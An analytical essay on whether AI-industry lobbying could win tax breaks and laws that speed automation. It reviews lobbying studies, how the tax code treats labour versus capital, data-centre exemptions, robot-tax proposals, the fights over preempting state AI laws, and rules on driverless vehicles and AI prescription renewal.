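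The returns are less certain than the tiny effect on the odds. Kang could not observe what most policies were worth to companies, so he inferred it partly from how much they lobbied. He assumed that companies stop spending when another dollar would earn back only a dollar, so a company that wasted money on lobbyists would look like one with a lot at stake. Reassuringly, the 27 policies that listed an amount of federal spending averaged $736 million, close to the $770 million that the model gives for policies aimed at renewable energy companies.

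If the assumption is right, lobbying can be very profitable on average even though the last dollar spent earns no profit. This matters for the loop because new profits from automation would pay for lobbying beyond what companies already do. Companies would have a reason to lobby more only if those profits came with new rules to fight over or higher stakes in existing ones.

Kang also finds that lobbying works better against a policy than for it. Spending $3 million against a policy that would otherwise certainly pass cuts its chances by about 1.2 percentage points, while spending the same sum in support of a policy that would otherwise certainly fail raises its chances by 0.05 points. The estimate for opponents is imprecise, and the difference between the two effects may disappear under a different version of the model. But Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on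 climate policy* reports a similar pattern for the 2009 climate bill, with lobbying by companies that expected to lose significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain.

### Following 98 issues

Another way to avoid studying only successful lobbying is to choose issues at random. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists what they were working on, interviewed people on the various sides, and followed the resulting 98 issues for four years. About 60% of campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, and the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time.

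Money predicted so little partly because both sides usually had it. For example, telephone companies that wanted to abolish a tax on phone calls recruited consumer groups, which made it hard to call either side rich or poor. Big campaigns also tended to provoke big opposing campaigns. One side had far greater resources in only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side wanted change in 12 of those, and policy changed in five. It defended existing policy in the other seven, and the policy survived in six.

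Money does make some difference. When Baumgartner and colleagues compared each side's resources with its opponents', they found that a challenger with a large advantage had about a 32% chance of changing policy within two years, versus 17% for one at a large disadvantage. By four years the effect had faded. The online review *Informational Lobbying* likewise concludes, with only 60% confidence, that groups that out-lobby their opponents are slightly more likely to win. It describes the evidence as much worse than in most of social science.

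A 60% failure rate still means winning 40% of the time, which the Progressive Policy Institute considers impressive in Washington, where most proposals fail. Policy can also stay the same for years and then change suddenly. Because nobody knows when, groups that can afford to keep lobbyists in place have an advantage. Across the 98 issues, major changes were about twice as common as modest ones, which fits this pattern.

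Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed labour, but only nine of the 16 on which it opposed coalitions that included citizen groups. These numbers are small, but they give little reason to expect unions to stop automation on their own.

### The advantage of existing rules

An existing rule is hard to remove, whoever it favours. The insurer that wants to end human review must get a repeal through committees, both chambers and the governor, while the reviewers' union needs to block it at only one of those points. Existing limits on automation therefore have some protection even from a wealthy industry.

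If the insurer wins, however, the union is the one that needs a new law, and the insurer needs only one friendly committee chair to stop it. An industry may therefore have to beat its opponents only once, because it doesn't have to stay more powerful than they are to keep what it has won.

Many uses of AI have no specific rules yet, so in those areas an industry that wants to automate can benefit from Congress doing nothing. But federal preemption of state AI laws requires an act of Congress, so the companies that want it are challenging the status quo.

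Studies that count current disputes can also underestimate what money buys, because they miss old victories, such as a favourable law that an industry won 20 years ago and nobody has challenged since. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a small group of established lobbies gets its way even though total spending on the two sides tends to cancel out, and that past success gives these lobbies a reason to keep lobbying.

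### Whose preferences policy follows

The studies above test whether spending changes policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) measures influence on policy by any means, not only spending. Gilens and Page compared public opinion on 1,779 policy survey questions with what the government later did. They estimated the separate influence of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups by holding the views of the others constant. They found that the affluent and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none.

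Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Bashir (2015) also found that the two groups won about equally often when they differed. When opinions are this similar, it is difficult to tell statistically which group the government was responding to.

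Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but argue that this happens because richer people want them too. If so, ordinary people's influence is least secure on questions where the two groups disagree. Automation could become one of those questions if one group lives mainly on wages and the other increasingly on profits. But a record of 53 to 47 is far from domination by the rich. The "rich" in this research are also people around the top tenth of incomes, many of whom live on salaries that AI could threaten, so we can learn little from it about what a few billionaires can get.

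### Why a small industry can beat a large public

Business groups may get much of their influence from being small. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group have little reason to work for a shared benefit, since each will receive it anyway if others do the work. In a small group, each member gets a larger share and is more likely to contribute. George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can bring them subsidies or keep out competitors, and that politicians provide it in return for votes and money.

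For example, the US sugar programme transferred about $1.1 billion a year from consumers to the industry around 1990, when the country had about 250 million people. It cost each person roughly $4.40 a year, too little to justify the effort of opposing it, while a producer that stood to gain millions had good reason to hire a lobbyist.

Automation can impose small losses on many people and large losses on a few. If the insurer ends human review, thousands of policyholders face a slightly higher risk of a wrongly refused claim, and few will organise over it. The 60 reviewers each lose a salary, and they already know one another, which makes organising easier. The people who would have become reviewers in ten years are the hardest to organise, because they don't know they would have had the job. By Olson's reasoning, an industry should find it easier to win rules that stop future hiring than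 rules that eliminate existing jobs.

Small groups lose their advantage when somebody organises against them. Four political scientists report in Good Authority that, across the 98 issues, business and citizen groups did equally well when they faced opposition. Business did best when nobody opposed it, as when it won funding for Army helicopters, but officials mostly ignored citizen groups that had no opponents.

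Public attention also helps the larger group. *When and why does business lose* examines 112 controversial issues in European Union legislation and finds that the results moved towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what business did, especially where conflict was high. The European Commission was often on the citizen groups' side, so attention doesn't fully explain these results.

Industries can be divided too. Kang estimates that when energy companies lobbied on both sides of a policy, only about 20% of their effect cancelled out. A split industry is therefore weaker protection against lobbying than it might seem.

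None of this research measures lobbying over AI, which, unlike sugar, has the public's attention. Voters, reporters and rival super PACs have taken an interest in data centres and AI safety. But business lobbying works best when the public isn't paying attention, and an insurer's effort to delete one sentence about human review from a state insurance code may go unnoticed.

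## Tax rules that make machines cheaper than workers

The third link in the loop is the effect of rules on automation. Tax rules are a good place to look for this effect because they change what a firm pays for a worker or a machine, even when no legislator had automation in mind.

An effective tax rate is the share of the return on labour or capital that governments take after deductions and allowances. In the US, wages are subject to income tax and payroll tax, which takes 15.3% of most people's pay. A firm that buys software pays tax on the profit it makes from the software, but can deduct the purchase from its taxable profit. The usual method, called depreciation, spreads the deduction over several years as the asset wears out. Expensing means deducting the whole cost in the first year.

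Expensing lets a firm earn the same percentage return on an investment as it would without corporate tax. At a tax rate of 21%, a firm that spends $100,000 on software and expenses it pays $21,000 less tax that year, so the software costs it $79,000. The government then takes 21% of what the software earns. The firm has paid 79% of the cost and keeps 79% of the earnings, so its percentage return is unchanged. If it borrows the money and deducts the interest as well, the tax can become a subsidy.

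Firms also deduct wages in full, so expensing software only gives it the same tax treatment within the firm. The imbalance arises mostly because workers pay payroll and income tax on their wages, while investors pay less on their gains. *The Turing Trap* (2022) notes that the top US rates on the two kinds of income were equal in 1986, but by 2021 were 37% on labour and 20% on long-term capital gains.

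### When the costlier option wins

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the effective tax rate on US labour is 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the benefits people lose when they find work. They estimate that the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation rules explain about half of that fall up to the 2010s.

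Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers costs it $60,000 a year. Taxes at a rate of 25.5% come to $15,300, leaving the reviewer $44,700, the least they would accept for the job. Software that does the same reviews costs $50,000 a year before tax: $45,000 to run and replace it, and a $5,000 return for investors. If investors are still to receive $5,000 after an effective tax of 5% on their return, the cost rises to $50,263.

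Without taxes, the insurer would keep the reviewer, who costs $5,300 less than the software, but taxes make the software $9,737 cheaper. The government loses about $15,037 in revenue, so the insurer and government together are $5,300 worse off. Automation is profitable for the insurer even though it produces the same reviews at a higher real cost.

The tax on the reviewer's wage makes the insurer replace the reviewer with software. The light tax on software has little effect. Taxing the software's return at 25.5% would add less than $1,500 to the bill, and the insurer would still automate.

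The loss also depends on whether the reviewer finds comparable work. If the reviewer quickly finds another job that pays $60,000, the government keeps its revenue, and the economy has gained $60,000 of work for $50,000 of software. The tax code wastes resources only if some of the people it displaces stop working or end up in worse jobs.

### What a balanced code would change

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, firms produce goods by completing many tasks, ranked by how much better people are at them than machines. Firms give tasks below some threshold to machines and the rest to people. When machines get cheaper, the threshold rises. At the threshold, machines and people cost the firm nearly the same, so automating those tasks saves little but still displaces the people who did them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

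The model's best tax rate, t, on capital follows from this formula:

t / (1 − t) = m / [(1 + m) × e]

Here e is how strongly the supply of capital responds to the return its owners keep after tax, and m is the social value of an extra dollar of public revenue. The less the supply responds, the higher the tax can be. The formula for labour is the same, with its own e, minus a term for bargaining and other frictions that already keep employment too low. The researchers set e at 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labour, which are close enough that the two rates would be almost equal if the labour market worked perfectly. The frictions lower the best rate on labour to 18.2% and raise the best rate on capital to 26.7%.

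Moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to those rates would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points, and reduce the range of tasks that firms automate by 4.1%. Welfare would rise modestly, by the equivalent of a 0.38% increase in consumption. These figures come from a calibrated model rather than an actual tax change. With frictions in capital markets as large as those in labour markets, the model's gains in employment and welfare are about half as big.

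The effects of past tax cuts matter more for the loop. In the model, the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s widened the range of automated tasks by just under 2% and lowered the labour share by 0.3 percentage points. The actual labour share in private business outside farming fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017. The periods differ, but on these numbers the tax cuts account for little of the decline.

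In the model, the cuts raised employment by about 1%, because cheaper capital makes the whole economy larger. But each job cost $162,851 in lost revenue, compared with $45,954 under a payroll tax cut with the same total cost.

### Who won expensing

In 2002, Congress introduced "bonus" depreciation, which let firms deduct an extra 30% of a purchase immediately. It later raised the share to 50%, and the 2017 reform raised it to 100% for 2018 to 2022, after which it began to shrink. The tax law of July 2025 made the 100% deduction permanent. It also let companies deduct the cost of US research immediately again, instead of over five years as they had since 2022. Much research spending goes to engineers' salaries, so this deduction makes engineers cheaper to employ, including those who build systems that replace other workers.

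General business groups, including the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, campaigned for these rules. Bonus depreciation began in 2002, two decades before ChatGPT, so AI profits can't have paid for its introduction. Lawmakers mostly defended it as a way to stimulate investment in a weak economy, and a factory owner buying a lathe gets the same deduction as a company buying AI chips.

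Even so, technology companies now gain a lot from such rules. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites an estimate that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax for a deduction to reduce. They gain indirectly if the companies that own their data centres pass on some of the saving. The loop could start here in the future if AI companies defend a favourable rule that other industries won.

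### State exemptions for data centres

Data-centre tax exemptions are a better example of AI profits funding favourable rules, because the companies that gain from them lobby for them. News From The States reports that 38 states have tax incentives for data centres. In 37 of them, the main incentive is an exemption from sales tax on equipment such as chips, servers and cooling systems, according to Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*.

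The cost of tax breaks for data centres has risen much faster than legislators expected. Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). Georgia raised its estimate of the loss for the 2026 fiscal year by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed's account of a study by Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies to companies. When Virginia approved its exemption in 2008, it expected to lose about $1.5 million a year. As the industry grew, the loss reached $750 million in 2023, 500 times as much, according to Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets*.

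By 2026 some Virginia lawmakers wanted to phase out the exemption before its scheduled end in 2035, and the dispute held up the state budget. Popular Information reports that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, had donated more than $400,000 in the state since 2024. A group the coalition set up had also spent at least $700,000 on digital marketing in the 2024 fiscal year. In June, Virginia adopted the first statewide US tax on data centres' electricity use but kept the exemption (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

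That looks like money well spent, but Virginia also feared losing buildings to its neighbours if it ended the exemption. A vice president of the coalition told Spotlight PA (2026) that most states offer a similar exemption, so Pennsylvania would drive investors away by ending its own. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right. Each state has the same fear, even if all of them would be better off with no exemptions anywhere.

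This competition also makes the effect on automation hard to judge. An exemption that moves a data centre from Ohio to Virginia adds nothing to the country's computing power. When most states offer one, computing should get cheaper everywhere, though perhaps not by much. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that repeals could raise the cost of data centres by more than 7%. If data centres account for half the cost of the insurer's $50,000 software, a 7% increase would add $1,750 a year, and the insurer would still save almost $8,000 by replacing the reviewer.

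About two dozen states were considering rolling back the exemptions in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). Bills to scale back the subsidies failed in 17 states, by CBPP's count, so the industry mostly prevailed. But Ohio's governor has suspended new exemptions, and *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Washington's governor wants to end that state's remaining exemptions, which date from 2010.

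### The case for leaving machines untaxed

Many economists think governments should not tax machines. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that a government free to set its other taxes well should not tax the things firms use to produce other things. Such a tax pushes firms into wasteful methods, which leaves less for everyone to share. It can also raise prices at each later stage of production, since a tax on chips makes computing more expensive, then software, then insurance.

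In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this to AI and compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.) Reason Foundation defends the data-centre exemptions on similar grounds, pointing out that manufacturers have long had the same relief on their machinery. That is a good argument for exempting every business's equipment, but a weaker one for an exemption that a legislature wrote for a single industry.

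Acemoglu and colleagues accept the classic result that governments should leave automation decisions to firms if they tax labour and capital at the right rates. They argue for intervening only while the rates are wrong.

A second objection is that investment can help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that compared US counties with high and low exposure to bonus depreciation. The more exposed counties had 3.3% more investment and 2% more employment, with no change in wages. This is evidence against the claim that tax breaks for machines simply destroy jobs, although a county can gain jobs at another's expense, and none of the machines were today's AI systems. The Tax Foundation, a research group, similarly argues that supermarket self-checkout machines look useless to workers only if one ignores what cashiers do instead of scanning groceries.

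### How large a robot tax should be

A robot tax could still make sense as a way to help workers whom machines replace. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which young people choose their skills but older workers in routine jobs can no longer switch. Taxing robots in this model holds up the older workers' wages, so the best policy is to tax robots until that generation retires and then stop. The paper also finds that, under the current US tax system, combining a robot tax with a more progressive income tax would reduce inequality but cause a substantial loss of efficiency.

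*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) derives formulas for the best tax on robots while assuming little about how the economy works. The formulas mainly need evidence on how robots affect wages at different levels of income. With US estimates, they give a small tax, between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT News. The paper also finds that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

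Acemoglu and colleagues arrive at a higher figure, an automation tax of about 10%, for the case where governments cannot correct the taxes on labour and capital. The tax would apply only to tasks where people still have a comparative advantage, and firms would automate such a task only when doing so cut its cost by more than about 10%. In their model, the tax raises employment by 1.14% and lowers output by 0.1%. It is meant to increase employment, whereas Costinot and Werning want to redistribute income.

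That last condition may be impossible to administer. The economist Lawrence Katz, commenting on the paper, doubts that a tax office could tell which tasks a piece of software takes over, and expects firms to relabel their equipment to avoid the tax. The same program might help one claims handler work faster and replace another. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* raised the more basic problem of deciding what counts as one robot or one token.

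### Proposals in 2026

A bill from Representative Greg Casar would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. AI companies often charge by the token. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to one of the bill's sponsors, quoted by Thomson Reuters, it would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts". *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (Gordon and Patel) describes Senator Ron Wyden's proposal to limit tax benefits for new data centres and add an excise tax. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax that would give the public half the shares of leading AI companies.

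Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. But the proposed taxes would affect the insurer's choice differently. Sanders's tax would not change the price of software, and neither would the kind of token tax that Korinek and Lockwood accept, which would fall on consumers and exempt businesses. That token tax could raise money from people who chat with an AI at home, while the insurer would owe nothing on its claims software.

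Their main recommendation, to shift taxes from wages to consumption, would help the reviewer less than it seems to. A lower tax on wages makes the reviewer cheaper to employ, but a higher tax on spending makes each dollar of pay buy less, so the reviewer needs higher pay to accept the job. The gain comes from also taxing people who live on profits or savings, which allows a lower rate for everyone. Ramzanali's list includes a more direct remedy, equal tax treatment of labour and capital.

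Some support for taxing AI has come from the industry. In a 2025 interview with Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government might take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, and admitted that this was not in his economic interest. His suggestion is hard to explain if AI companies use their influence only to lower their own taxes, as a simple version of the loop assumes. Still, suggesting a tax in an interview takes much less effort than lobbying for one. The tax would also be far too small to save the reviewer's job. Even if the insurer's whole $50,000 went to an AI company that passed on the full 3%, the software would cost only $1,500 more a year.

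## Laws that permit or limit automation

Taxes change the price of replacing a worker, but a law can forbid it outright, as the human-review rule did for the insurer's 60 reviewers. California has had a real law of this kind in effect since January 2025. Health insurers there may use AI to help process requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another licensed clinician may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the law.

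Repealing such a rule would favour automation, but it would benefit any particular AI company less, because the insurer could buy software from any supplier.

Suppose instead that the government required a licence to train the most advanced models, and that meeting its terms cost $100 million a year. A laboratory with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay, but a startup with $50 million could not. The licence would protect the laboratory from new competitors and let it charge more. The insurer's software would then cost more, and automation would slow down. So AI companies can win a rule that makes them richer but doesn't complete the loop, because the loop needs rules that lead to more automation.

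In the American fight over preemption, the early proposals would have helped both AI companies and automation, while the later ones mostly concern AI companies. People often miss this difference and treat the fight as a single question of whether the AI industry gets its way.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that make AI easier to use. Under the bill, states probably could not have enforced a rule requiring human review of refused claims.

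The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025)). Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where a budget bill can pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern money. Cruz's committee tied the moratorium to $500 million in broadband funding (Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*).

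Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. AI companies were divided, and Quartz lists Anthropic among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about the moratorium's effect on state child safety and privacy laws. She agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, then withdrew her support and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

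The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* reports that Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, so Cruz must have voted to delete his own proposal. A day earlier, supporters had a deal that might have passed, but once Blackburn withdrew from it, they had nothing to gain from losing narrowly.

### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sacks led a late push for it, and the major AI developers argued that separate state rules would slow innovation, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

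The opponents had little in common apart from this issue. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. All objected to blocking state laws without a strong federal law to replace them. A letter from Representative Doris Matsui (2025) cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security.

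On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). This time preemption didn't even pass the House. A civil rights advocate quoted in Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) said technology companies had increased their lobbying since the first attempt. If so, they achieved less despite spending more, which counts against the simple view that more spending brings more favourable rules.

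### The executive order

In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules can override a state AI law where the two conflict. EPIC denied that the commission had that power either.

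The order did not discourage state legislators much. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and an Illinois bill requiring independent audits of large AI developers passed almost unanimously, according to the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). But many legislators had backed away from broader bills, such as those holding developers responsible for biased systems, after governors vetoed or blocked them.

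Colorado offers the strongest evidence that the order worked. Its 2024 AI Act put duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The replacement probably favours automation, because it makes automated decisions cheaper for employers and lenders. But Colorado's legislature had already postponed the original law once, so it might have weakened the law even without the lawsuits.

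### Three years of preemption, with audits

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws, it included federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and pay licensed independent organisations to audit them, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would move safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

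Under this draft, states could still regulate how firms use AI. A law that requires human review of refused insurance claims would survive, because it governs how the insurer uses the software. The draft would also require employers to give 60 days' notice when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and to estimate the share of the job losses that AI had caused, which could slightly slow automation.

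The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union called the draft bipartisan AI regulation bill "a giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology industry group, disliked the bill's audits, and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called its preemption of state laws a "non-starter". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger AI rules, argued that the draft would turn the existing state minimum into a federal maximum.

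On 23 July the sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no layoff-notice requirement. The bill would preempt only new state duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use for up to 90 days at a time if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

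Startups would avoid this bill's audits and assessments, so it does not fit well with the common suspicion that large laboratories want AI safety rules in order to keep out small rivals. The annual audits would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and the continuous outside assessments only to those that had spent at least $10 billion. The large laboratories could still gain from having one regulator instead of several, but the bill would barely affect whether the insurer may replace its reviewers.

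### The case for one national standard

Supporters of national rules argue that because a developer trains one model and sells it in every state, a strict law in California can in effect set the rules for people in Texas who never voted for it. Quinlan quotes Trump as saying that a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" would let China catch up. Obernolte wants clear rules for developers that also protect the public from catastrophe (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan's office argued that the federal government could carry out transparency and auditing rules better than the states.

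State laws differ in their reporting deadlines and fines. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The maximum fine for repeat violations is $1 million in California and $3 million in the other two states. A company can handle differences this small by following the strictest rule everywhere. But state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, so the differences could multiply.

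This is a good argument for national rules on building models, provided that Congress writes some, but a much weaker one for national rules on using them. Insurers already follow a different insurance code in each state, and one state's requirement for human review doesn't prevent an insurer from automating in other states.

### After the elections

Senators were working on their own version before the November elections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Cruz had favoured a plain moratorium fifteen months earlier.

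The Democrats' victory has shifted the bargaining further. On 19 November Trahan's office called for "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. The industry would then lose most of what it wanted from preemption, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law. As of early December the states' laws remain in force, Congress has not preempted them, and the FRONTIER Act is still in committee. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

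Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger bill with narrower preemption to pass in early 2027. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. But if Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory AI rules, but a policy analyst quoted in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) suggests that Democrats could attach such rules to must-pass bills, the method Scalise tried in 2025.

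Leading Democrats have talked mostly about independent tests of AI models, companies' liability for harm, and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Liability could make some firms more cautious about automating, but none of this would require an employer to keep a person in a job.

### Permission to cooperate

AI companies have also sought relief from antitrust law so that they can coordinate on safety. Gold reports that they were raising antitrust issues in Washington in October 2026. If two companies agreed to delay their next models until they had better safeguards, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restraint on competition.

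In 2015, Congress made a limited exception to antitrust law so that companies could share information about cyber threats. The June draft would have extended that exception through fiscal year 2035. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed amending the next defence bill to address collaboration on AI security risks. Their amendment takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 act (govinfo).

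An agreement among AI laboratories to slow down goes much further than sharing warnings about hackers. An antitrust exemption broad enough to cover a joint pause could make everyone safer, but it could also let the laboratories restrict supply and raise prices, as a cartel does. Either way, it would slow automation and might make AI companies richer.

### Driverless lorries and taxis

Some laws directly require a person to do a task. For years, California's vehicle regulator did not let companies test driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds on public roads. When it considered changing this, the Teamsters union, which represents many lorry drivers, asked the legislature to require a trained human in every heavy autonomous lorry. Autonomous vehicle companies and business groups opposed the bill. The legislature passed it by large majorities in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed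 it, arguing that the regulator already had the powers it needed. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In April 2025, the regulator proposed rules that would let companies test heavy driverless lorries.

The union won over nearly the whole California legislature, but the governor vetoed the bill. The legislature has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years, so an industry that opposes a bill there needs to persuade only the governor. Texas, by contrast, legalised vehicles with no human inside in 2017 and barred its cities from making their own rules (state preemption). Aurora started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without drivers in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the lorry's manufacturer asked for one, though the law did not require it.

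A federal rule reserved another task for humans almost by accident. When a lorry stops on a highway, the driver must put out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes. A driverless lorry has nobody to do this, so the rule could have kept a driver in every cab. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Unions objected, and the Biden administration refused in December 2024, saying that the companies had not shown the lights would be as safe. In October 2025 the Trump administration granted Aurora a temporary waiver, a change few voters would have noticed.

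In August 2023 California's utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. Taxi drivers and the Teamsters objected, and the city's fire department complained that the cars blocked emergency crews. Two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. The crash did more than the city's objections to stop Cruise, but Waymo kept operating.

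An old rule can protect drivers' jobs. New York State law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, except in approved tests. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, a change Waymo wanted. Drivers' groups and transport unions fought the plan, and Hochul dropped it in February because the legislature would not support it.

None of these cases shows whether the industry captured lawmakers or regulators, because safety could also be a reason to allow driverless vehicles. Waymo reports that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The company has an obvious interest in that figure, but if it is roughly right, a law that requires a driver could lead to more deaths. Driverless lorries have a much shorter record, so the safety argument is weaker for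 them.

### AI that renews prescriptions

US federal law allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law". Each state decides whom to license, and until recently every state licensed only people.

In 2024 Utah created an office that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. One such company, Doctronic, applied to let its system renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, and the state announced the trial in January 2026. A patient pays about $4, answers questions about their health, and can get a renewal for one of roughly 190 common medicines. The trial excludes controlled drugs and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone, and the system refers difficult cases to a doctor.

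Doctronic and Utah officials argued that the system would save money and keep patients from running out of medicine, especially in rural areas with few doctors. The American Medical Association warned that AI without a doctor's involvement could put patients at risk. For instance, it might miss a dangerous drug interaction. But doctors also earn money from visits that a $4 renewal would replace, so both sides had a financial interest as well as a reasonable argument.

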